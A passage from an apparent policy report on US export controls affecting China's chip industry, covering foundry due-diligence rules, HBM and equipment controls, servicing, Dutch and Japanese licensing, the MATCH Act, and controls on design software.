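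If the same company designed an AI processor with two 250-square-millimetre dies and HBM, each die would have a transistor count of about 23 billion, which is below the limit, but together they would have more than 45 billion. Neither TSMC nor ASE could clear the package, so the designer would need a licence. Sophgo's method would also fail, because nobody could clear the dies without knowing who would package them and what else the package would contain.

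The transistor count is only a proxy for performance, so some controlled chips could pass the test. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 square millimetres, for a performance density of about 6.0. A 320-square-millimetre slice of that design would have a count of about 29 billion on the same 7-nanometre process, below the limit. But its TPP would be about 1,930 and its density still 6.0, so it would fall under 3A090.a. Passing the test doesn't make such a chip legal to sell to China, but the foundry might never discover what it was. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit would be an advanced AI chip.

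### Who can vouch for a chip

The 33 companies on BIS's first list of approved designers included Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek, Boeing, and the payments company Block. A committee of US agencies reviews new applicants' compliance history, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply because, according to BIS, their governments might press them to lie to foundries.

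The process is easier for authorised designers. A company qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agrees to supply its foundry with information for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The status was meant to be temporary, for companies that BIS had not yet vetted. It was due to become harder to get on 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer is authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application. BIS expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

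The foundry does most of the reporting. Every quarter, it must tell BIS which authorised designers bought chips that fall, or are presumed to fall, under 3A090.a, and give the product names and quantities. It must also submit a vetting form for each such designer, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry must investigate any worrying answer before it ships the chips. It doesn't have to file these reports for approved designers.

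The rule also affects undisputed AI processors. TSMC and its partners need to move unfinished Nvidia dies between factories, and a licence exception for manufacturing allows this outside Macau and the D:5 countries. For 3A090.a chips, BIS limited the exception to products from approved or authorised designers.

The approved OSAT list has 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Intel and TSMC. BIS drew the list from companies that already packaged or tested advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the rule's two main purposes were to give the US government direct oversight of designers and packaging companies and to ensure that exported chips were classified correctly.

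How strictly BIS enforced these controls is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a US House member was calling on the government to enforce the rule, which suggests at least some in Congress thought it was not doing so.

### What changed in November 2026

Until 19 November 2026, a foundry or approved OSAT could vouch for a Chinese designer's chip, though the designer itself could not. Under the November 2026 rule, attestations from foundries and OSATs no longer count if the designer is located in certain countries or has its ultimate parent there (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in the Korean newspaper ETNews). These are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, and the five countries, including Singapore, that the rule singled out for diversion risk.

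Only evidence from an approved or authorised designer remains. Chinese companies cannot be either, so they now need a licence for almost any chip that a foreign foundry makes for them at 16 nanometres or below. A Singaporean designer without a Chinese parent can still apply for approval, but it cannot be authorised in the meantime because Singapore is not an eligible country.

BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. 이 explains more specifically that Chinese investors could set up a shell company in Southeast Asia, split an AI processor into pieces with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The A100 example shows that this was technically possible, but it is harder to tell how often it happened. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*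 (2026), a source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before the rule, but Reuters could not verify how they had arranged it.

TSMC responded immediately by ordering a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to The Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, as long as their chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Japan, Europe or the United States.

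The rule affects many products that have little to do with AI. Morales (2026) points out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old and that the restrictions threaten supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A Chinese television processor with 9 billion transistors, which TSMC itself could have cleared a week earlier, now faces the same presumption as an AI processor. BIS could fix this by licensing such chips quickly or by restoring the transistor test for very small ones. Morrison Foerster expect "major implications for a broad set of industries" from parts of the rule that few companies had anticipated, and note that the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

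In South Korea, the change affects Samsung both as a foundry and as a company on the approved OSAT list. It can no longer clear chips for Chinese or Southeast Asian designers in either role. The Financial Times reported on 19 November that Samsung, like TSMC, had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Samsung is a distant second to TSMC in advanced fabrication and has been trying to win more outside customers, so losing customers would hurt it more than TSMC.

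Five other Korean companies are on the approved list: Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. According to 이, their approval mainly helped small designers that had none of their own, which could get chips out quickly by using a listed packaging company. The Korean firms can still offer this to designers in places such as Japan and Europe. But many designers there can already vouch for themselves as authorised companies, at least until the end of 2026, so the firms have lost the customers that needed them most. Nobody has published a figure for how much business is at stake.

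### The control on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 BIS added HBM to the control list as 3A090.c. The test is a chip's memory bandwidth density:

- Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes a second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

Memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre needs a licence for export to Macau or a D:5 country. One of the H200's stacks delivers 800 gigabytes a second from about 120 square millimetres, or between 6 and 7 per square millimetre. The fast memory on a new gaming card delivers less than 1. HBM is so far above the limit that a manufacturer can't easily redesign it to comply, as Nvidia did with its processors, without losing most of what makes it useful. The limit applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's official HBM standard, so renaming the product would not avoid the control.

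The foreign direct product rule extends US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to HBM made in South Korea. A licence exception allows some older HBM, with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, to be sold for packaging under conditions meant to keep track of the stacks.

HBM already mounted beside a processor is excluded from 3A090.c only if the package's main function is processing. Without this exclusion, every AI chip with HBM would fall under 3A090.c, however weak its processor. HBM stacks sit on a base die that contains some logic, and a seller might have argued that this logic made the stack a processor. BIS therefore specified in the rule that a stack on such a control die still counts as HBM.

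But the exclusion leaves another gap. A buyer who mainly wanted the memory could order a package with plenty of HBM and a small, weak processor, then remove the stacks. The HBM control would not apply to the package. Before November 2026, the foundry rule would not have stopped it either, because a package with HBM could pass the test if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Even now, the presumption doesn't apply to a processor made with an older planar process such as 28 nanometres. TSMC bans HBM in its Chinese customers' 28- and 40-nanometre chips, which goes further than the presumption requires and closes this gap for the orders the ban covers.

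BIS has also tried to prevent China from making its own HBM. Exporters need a licence to supply Chinese factories that make "advanced-node" memory, and in January 2025 BIS broadened the definition after finding that its figures, which came from a theoretical model, missed some real products. It raised the maximum size of a memory cell from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the minimum density from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added memory dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, a criterion that targets HBM because ordinary memory chips don't need thousands of these vertical wires.

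### Packaging tools and China's packaging industry

American controls on packaging equipment are much narrower. In the equipment lists that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, the entries for packaging mainly concern through-silicon vias. One covers machines that etch the holes, if they meet all of these conditions:

- They remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute.
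- The depth of the holes varies by no more than 2 per cent across the wafer.
- They can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

Another control covers certain etching machines that expose the vias from the back of a thinned wafer and correct for uneven grinding. The lists of tools restricted for China do not include bonding machines, dicing machines (which cut wafers into dies) or wafer grinders. A Chinese packaging company can therefore buy a hybrid bonder for stacking dies, unless the company is on the Entity List or the planned use triggers another control.

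BIS has not explained the omission, but two reasons are plausible. Factories use the same bonders and grinders for huge numbers of ordinary chips. Many of the best suppliers are foreign, including Besi of the Netherlands for hybrid bonding and Disco of Japan for cutting and grinding. An American control would therefore need either Dutch and Japanese support or another extension of the foreign direct product rule.

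Chinese companies are expanding quickly in chip packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian were among the world's larger outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) before the controls. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) describes a broader effort that now includes specialist packaging houses and start-ups working on chiplets (small dies designed to be joined in one package). These companies increasingly target AI and high-performance computing. The Chinese government has proposed its own export controls on 2.5D and 3D chip design.

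Chinese toolmakers are also moving into packaging equipment. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), Naura is developing hybrid bonding machines, AMEC is working on machines that cut wafers with plasma, and HuaHai Qingke is adapting its polishing tools. All three already sell equipment for earlier stages of chipmaking, and packaging now uses much of the same etching, deposition and polishing technology. The evidence is fairly weak because AsiaAI.FYI is a newsletter that uses AI to summarise Asian reporting, in this case an ETNews article. The newsletter also says customers are still testing much of the equipment, so volume production may not be close.

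If the tools work, they would protect Chinese packaging companies against future controls on bonders and grinders. They would do less to relieve the shortage of advanced logic dies and HBM, both of which a Chinese company needs to build an AI processor. TSMC will no longer make the dies for it without a licence, and foreign suppliers cannot freely sell it HBM. Its alternatives are dies from SMIC and the HBM that CXMT is trying to make, and the supply of both limits how many Ascend processors Huawei can make.

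## Controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing

Equipment limits how many AI dies SMIC can make and how much HBM CXMT can make. Both companies still buy much of their equipment abroad. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives calculated that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five largest suppliers: ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. Much of that trade was legal.

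American rules restrict equipment according to the type of machine, the chips a factory makes, and the company that owns the factory. They also restrict the help that Americans can give. The Netherlands and Japan restrict certain machines too, but have mostly not adopted the other American restrictions. In December 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press them to do so.

### How older machines make advanced chips

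A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, and its lenses shrink the pattern onto the wafer. A simple formula gives the finest pattern it can print in one exposure:

- Smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the factory's process and can't go below 0.25.

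The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With air between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture reaches about 0.93, which limits printed lines to a minimum width of 52 nanometres. Immersion machines fill the gap with water, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to 36 nanometres. In practice, factories achieve about 38 to 40 nanometres. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print lines about three times finer.

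TSMC's first 7-nanometre process had metal lines 40 nanometres apart, which is a half-pitch of 20. A single immersion exposure can't print that, but TSMC made the process without EUV by building up each pattern in several passes. One common method works like this:

1. The lithography machine prints lines 80 nanometres apart.
2. A deposition machine coats the sides of each line with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the original lines and leaves the film standing. There are now twice as many lines, 40 nanometres apart.
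4. Another etching step cuts this finer pattern into the wafer.

Repeating the process halves the spacing again. In another method, the factory prints half of the pattern, etches it, and then prints the other half in the gaps. The second exposure has to land within a nanometre or two of its intended position. Engineers call this accuracy overlay, and regulators use it to distinguish one immersion machine from another.

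SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips in this way. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that the process costs more and yields fewer good chips, but still lets Huawei produce its Ascend processors. The extra steps raise the cost. If every pass ruins 1 per cent of the chips on a wafer and a chip has ten difficult layers, a factory that uses one pass per layer loses about 10 per cent of its chips. With four passes per layer, it loses about a third and uses its lithography machines for four times as long.

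A factory that uses multiple patterning instead of EUV needs more deposition and etching machines for the same output, and it needs good inspection machines to find errors before they spoil later layers. American companies are strongest in these areas, so the United States can restrict much of this equipment without help from the Netherlands.

### The American layers of control

The control list covers specific types of machine, which need a licence for China whatever the buyer plans to make with them. ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002 include EUV lithography machines, the more accurate immersion machines, and many tools for deposition, etching and inspection. In December 2024 BIS added more types and extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment from countries such as South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, where some American toolmakers have factories. It exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about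 30 other countries.

The end-use control covers all other items subject to American export law, including pumps, valves and bolts, if the seller knows that they will go to a Chinese factory making "advanced-node" chips. These are logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below or with non-planar transistors, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and the denser types of DRAM. A similar rule covers parts for Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment.

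The Entity List adds licence requirements for named companies. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of flash memory, two years later. In December 2024 BIS added 140 more organisations, many of them toolmakers. It also marked some chip factories with "footnote 5", which extends American jurisdiction to more of the foreign-made equipment those factories might buy.

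The last layer of controls applies to people. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies ("US persons") have needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if the machine involved has no American content. ASML told its American employees within days to stop serving Chinese customers, and American toolmakers pulled engineers out of YMTC. A year later BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries. An American engineer at ASML can therefore do work that Lam Research, an American company, can't send anyone to do.

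SMIC's site in Shanghai shows how these layers combine. One subsidiary there, SMIC South, makes the company's most advanced chips, while other buildings make chips at 28 nanometres and older for products such as household appliances. Because SMIC is on the Entity List, an American company needs a licence to sell it even an etching machine that is not on the control list. If the machine is for SMIC South, officials apply a presumption of denial. If the same machine is for a 28-nanometre line, they consider the application case by case and have often approved it. SMIC's suppliers received 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, in about six months, according to figures that Congress released in 2021.

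BIS applies these controls by building rather than by company or campus. This spares ordinary chip production, but a buyer can move a machine to another building after delivery, and can move wafers even more easily. In December 2024 BIS told sellers to treat a bridge or tunnel between an older factory and an advanced one as a warning sign.

BIS can also restrict exports to a particular factory by sending a supplier an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without a public rule. In 2022 BIS sent such letters to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA about Chinese factories working below 14 nanometres, several months before it published the October rule. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the Commerce Department had sent dozens of letters to SMIC's American suppliers in late 2023, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC South. Huawei had released a phone with a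 7-nanometre SMIC processor shortly before those letters were sent. BIS can issue letters quickly, but they bind only the companies that receive them, so a Japanese competitor could continue selling.

### Dutch and Japanese licensing

The Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. It had no published rule for immersion machines until September 2023, when it began requiring a national licence to export the most accurate ones. The rule applies to exports to any country outside the European Union and does not name China. The rule led to some abrupt decisions. At the start of 2024, for instance, the government partly revoked a licence it had already given ASML for two newer models.

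| ASML machine | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV | No sales to China |
| Immersion, NXT:2000i and newer | Dutch licence since September 2023 |
| Immersion, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Dutch licence since September 2024 |
| DUV without immersion | Generally no licence |

The United States and the Netherlands both claimed jurisdiction over the machines in the third row. The first Dutch rule did not cover these older NXT machines, which have an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over them if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory, but it offered to give up this control for any exporting country that put the machines on its own list. The Dutch government listed them eleven months later and regained control of the export decisions. In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment to its list.

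Since July 2023, Japan has controlled exports of 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. Exporters need an individual licence for most countries but can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly destinations. Like the Dutch rule, Japan's rules do not mention China.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan now all control exports of EUV lithography machines, the most advanced immersion lithography machines and a range of other tools for advanced processes. The main gap is that neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a general rule that stops its companies from selling unlisted equipment to factories that make advanced chips. Neither country has anything like the US-persons rule either. American toolmakers have complained about this gap since 2022.

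### Why servicing and components matter

Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. Engineers recalibrate them, replace lasers and optical parts, and update their software, and many factories have the supplier's staff on site. A factory that loses this support keeps running, but its machines slowly become less accurate. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), yields at a Chinese factory without ASML's maintenance would fall within 12 to 18 months.

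The American rules have restricted servicing at advanced factories since 2022. The Dutch government licenses some spare parts and software for controlled machines, but most of the work of ASML's engineers in China has continued. The consultancy Capstone notes in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* that the Biden administration put significant diplomatic pressure on allies over servicing but never got full agreement.

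Allies have good reasons to resist a ban on servicing. Unlike a ban on new sales, which affects future business, it breaks contracts for machines that customers bought legally. But a servicing ban may be the only restriction that still has much effect. According to IO+, more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in China. CXMT and YMTC have also stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion.

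The dispute over components concerns Chinese toolmakers such as Naura, which need power generators, vacuum parts and precise ceramic plates that hold the wafer in place. BIS restricts American exports of these parts for use in Chinese chipmaking machines. If Japanese and European suppliers keep selling equivalents, the restriction mainly moves the business to them, and their sales help China build machines that will compete with ASML's.

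### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Companies from countries friendly to the United States own some of the advanced factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips at 16 and 28 nanometres in Nanjing. The October 2022 rules would have cut these companies off from American equipment along with their Chinese competitors, so BIS gave them one-year authorisations. In 2023 it made Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end users" for this equipment, a status with no expiry date that let suppliers ship to the named factories without individual licences. TSMC obtained the same status in 2024.

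In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from the Korean companies' factories at the end of the year, and it soon told TSMC the same. BIS described the authorisations as a loophole that put American chipmakers at a disadvantage. It said it intended to grant licences for what the factories needed to keep running, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. It estimated that the change would add about 1,000 licence applications a year.

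That would have been hard to manage, because a memory factory may need thousands of different parts and its operators can't always predict which will fail. The companies and the South Korean government lobbied for a compromise. At the end of December 2025 the United States approved annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix covering equipment for all of 2026, and TSMC announced a similar licence for Nanjing on 1 January.

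These approvals last for one year, so all three companies need new ones to keep bringing in American equipment in 2027. The factories still have their supply, but long-term planning is difficult because a memory maker normally decides on a new generation of equipment several years ahead and now can't be sure it will be able to install it. The annual review also gives the US government a regular opportunity to ask South Korea and Taiwan for something in return.

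### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026. US administrations had usually adopted stricter rules first and then given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks this grace period is over.

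The original House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has two parts. One would restrict "chokepoint" machines and components for all of China, including factories that make only older chips. A machine or component would count as a chokepoint if China doesn't produce an equivalent in large numbers. The other part would restrict nearly everything, including servicing, for factories that make advanced chips or belong to certain companies. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include installation, repair, training, software updates, remote troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance.

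The sponsors of H.R. 8170 soon softened it with a substitute text dated 20 April. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies more time and relaxed the licensing policy. In June the bill's lead House sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding a similar version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Bill of April 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
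|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for chokepoint machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |
| Machines named | All immersion DUV; tools for through-silicon vias, cryogenic etching and cobalt deposition | Those in ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002, plus further lithography machines |
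| Companies whose factories it covers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers and their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already under US restrictions; Chinese toolmakers |

The June text adds the further lithography machines by citing part of ECCN 3B993 without one of its technical conditions, apparently to cover immersion machines regardless of their overlay. The text no longer names Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, but the company's factories would still fall under the bill if they made advanced chips.

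Both versions exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could therefore keep their present sites supplied under the existing licences. The exemption would not cover new factories or existing ones sold to a Chinese buyer.

The deadlines would run from the day the President signed the bill. American officials would have to start negotiating with allies immediately and list the machines and factories within 60 days under the first version of the bill, or 90 under the later ones. By the final deadline, they would have to tell Congress whether every allied supplier had adopted equivalent controls and, if not, which ones had not. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the 240-day deadline on 28 August.

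If an ally declined, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's equipment. It could do so in two ways:

- **Through the finished machine.** The bill covers foreign goods with any controlled American content, and goods with chips that someone probably made using American technology. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip.
- **Through the parts.** Commerce could forbid the use of American components in machines for China. The June version asks officials to consider light sources, lasers and optics, among others. ASML gets many of its DUV light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

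Commerce would also have to send letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers explaining the new obligations and penalties. If the ally later adopted its own controls, officials could lift the American ones. If the ally then backed out, officials would have 60 days to restore the American controls. The law would expire after five years.

Another clause is meant to keep American companies from being the only ones to lose their Chinese customers. Under it, nothing in the bill directs officials to adopt unilateral controls if allied rules do not have the same practical effect.

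### The bill in Congress

Semafor reported in August that three conservative groups had asked House leaders to put the MATCH Act and two other chip bills into the defence bill, and that the White House opposed them. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

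Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill with a version of the MATCH Act in it. The House could vote the same week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The article quotes McGuire, the former official who helped develop the chip controls, as saying that this version was softer than the original. The bill would still stop companies from using American technology in exports of several advanced tools that they can currently sell to China. The article does not give this version's deadline for allies. The Senate would also have to pass the bill and the President would have to sign it.

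The MATCH Act is more likely to become law as part of the defence bill, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and presidents rarely veto it. A president who opposed the chip provisions would have to reject military funding and pay as well, or get the provisions removed before the final vote.

### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that China's progress in AI chips depends on machines it can't yet make. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that DUV lithography is the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. Few companies supply the machines, which are the size of a bus and so can't be smuggled in a suitcase as chips can.

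A countrywide ban would also be easier to enforce than the present system, because inspectors would not have to work out which building in Shanghai a machine was for. The sponsors' statement, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, refers to closing loopholes for servicing and for particular companies, and to a fair market for American firms. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) describes the problem as an "allied gap". American toolmakers have indeed had to give up work that their Dutch and Japanese competitors can still do.

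John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, also argues that short-term sales to China threaten ASML's long-term position. He told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

### Dutch objections and ASML's exposure

The Dutch government mainly objects to another country deciding on Dutch exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The ministry does not object to export controls as such, but it wants to judge applications case by case and thinks controls work best when countries agree on them voluntarily.

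The Dutch parliament has asked Congress not to pass the Match Act in its present form, according to ANP's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma arranged to spend two days in Washington in the week of the expected House vote. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in June, partly to persuade Congress that it was a reliable partner (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026), but this doesn't seem to have worked.

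The Dutch can also call American policy inconsistent, because the Trump administration lets Nvidia sell the H200 to China and takes a quarter of the proceeds, while members of Congress want ASML to stop maintaining machines far less advanced than its best. Supporters of the MATCH Act can answer that many of them want to stop the chip sales too, and the defence bill contains measures on those sales. But Dutch ministers have to deal with the American government as a whole, and it looks to them as if only American companies get exceptions.

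ASML has a lot to lose. China accounted for 33 per cent of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. The company expects the share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Estimates of the damage vary widely:

- Critics of the bill often cite $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in lost service revenue, and up to $9 billion if ASML lost all its Chinese sales.
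- Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent.
- JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent in early December, on the expectation that the restrictions would end Chinese demand for its less advanced machines.

Dassen's figure would equal about €4.7 billion of ASML's 2025 revenue, several times the usual estimate for servicing alone. It probably includes lost sales of machines that customers would no longer buy if nobody could maintain them. Even so, the bill would not threaten ASML's survival, because demand for AI chips has kept orders for its most advanced machines high in other markets.

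Dassen also argues that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. A Chinese factory that can buy a reliable ASML machine has little reason to take a chance on a domestic one, but after a ban it would have no choice. Some critics add that Chinese engineers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have. But the Chinese government has been paying for domestic lithography for years and would continue without the MATCH Act. The bill might increase that effort, but it would also deprive Chinese factories of the foreign machines they depend on in the meantime.

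In 2026, China adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing SMIC's machines because of an American rule, it could face a case in China, but if it continued, it could lose access to the American parts it needs for every machine it builds.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on servicing, since Chinese memory makers already have machines in storage and would use a delay of 150 or 240 days to buy more. Servicing is also where the sponsors have conceded the most. Under the June text, an ally would have to require licences for servicing but would not have to refuse them. If the final law is the same, the Dutch government could require licences, approve most of ASML's applications, and argue that it had complied. American officials would then have to decide whether this had the "same practical effect"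 as their own policy.

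## Controls on know-how, design software and remote use of chips

Much of what ASML's engineers bring to a Chinese factory is knowledge, which they can pass on without shipping anything. A manager can explain a process to a colleague, a software company can email a licence key, and an AI developer in Beijing can rent a thousand processors in Malaysia over the internet. American export law has long covered the first two, but until 19 November 2026 BIS treated the third as largely outside its rules.

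### When an explanation counts as an export

The EAR define "technology" as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. This can be a blueprint, the settings for an etching step, or an engineer's advice over the phone. The rules do not cover published information or the results of ordinary university research. For most controlled machines, the control list has a matching entry for the technology to build them, so emailing the drawings to China can require a licence, as shipping the machine does.

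Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's own country. Reading a specification, having a conversation or getting hands-on training can all be enough, according to SLAC's *Deemed Export*, which gives guidance to staff at a Californian research laboratory.

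According to BIS's licensing guidelines, the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt, as are some protected groups, such as refugees.

Suppose a company in California designs light sources for EUV lithography machines and hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa as an engineer. BIS controls EUV technology for national security reasons, and sending it to China requires a licence. The company therefore needs a licence before it shows her its drawings, even if she never leaves California. It no longer needs one if she gets a green card. Nor does it need one if she becomes a Canadian citizen, because Canada would then be her most recent country of citizenship and the company could send the drawings there without a licence.

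The example would work differently at an AI chip company, because BIS justified its controls on AI chips for China on grounds of "regional stability", and controls of this kind don't apply to deemed exports, according to a guide in the National Law Review. A Chinese engineer in California can therefore help design a processor that her employer could not sell to China without a licence. An Iranian colleague would need a licence for the same work, because a separate anti-terrorism control does apply. BIS probably made this choice because American chip companies employ many Chinese engineers and would struggle to replace them. The exception leaves a fairly large gap, since engineers who return to China take their experience with them.

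### The 2025 ban on chip design software

The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form in which companies usually sell software. A Chinese engineer in California can therefore use Synopsys's design tools without an export licence, but sending those tools to Shanghai is an ordinary export.

Before May 2025, suppliers could sell standard design software to most Chinese chip designers without a licence. They needed one to sell to Huawei and other companies on the Entity List, and in August 2022 BIS had restricted software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type.

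In late May 2025 BIS sent Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA "is informed" letters like those it had sent to toolmakers in 2022. Cadence disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a licence to supply ordinary design software and technology if any party to the transaction was in China. Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders. China had provided about 16 per cent of Synopsys's revenue and about 12 per cent of Cadence's in their previous financial years. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, and the companies began restoring access.

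The timing suggests the order was mainly a bargaining move. American officials were accusing China of holding back rare-earth magnets that carmakers needed. In June the two governments agreed in London that China would approve more of those exports and the United States would drop some of its restrictions. Twelve days after the software order ended, China's competition regulator approved Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of the engineering software company Ansys, which had been waiting for Chinese clearance.

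Software suits this kind of bargaining because a letter to three companies can stop most of the supply, and another letter can restart it. Customers usually buy licences for a fixed period, so they need new keys from the supplier to keep using the software after that period ends. In a December 2024 rule, BIS clarified its controls on these keys, which now generally need the same permission as the software they unlock.

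But a ban takes a long time to do serious damage. Installed copies keep working until their licences run out, and most projects already under way can continue. Huawei had been under American restrictions for years when it released its phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in 2023. The same year, it said it had worked with Chinese companies to develop design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above. A longer ban would hurt most at the leading edge, where designers need tools that the supplier has tested with TSMC's or Samsung's latest process. But for AI chips, the foundry rules already keep Chinese designers from using those processes.

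The short ban also hurt the sellers. In September 2025 Synopsys partly blamed weak sales on export restrictions, which it said had disrupted new chip designs in China, and its shares lost about a third of their value in a day. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean can now tell customers that they might lose access to American tools again. President Trump strengthened that argument in October 2025 by threatening to restrict "any and all critical software" in response to new Chinese rare-earth controls. He dropped the threat within weeks as part of another truce.

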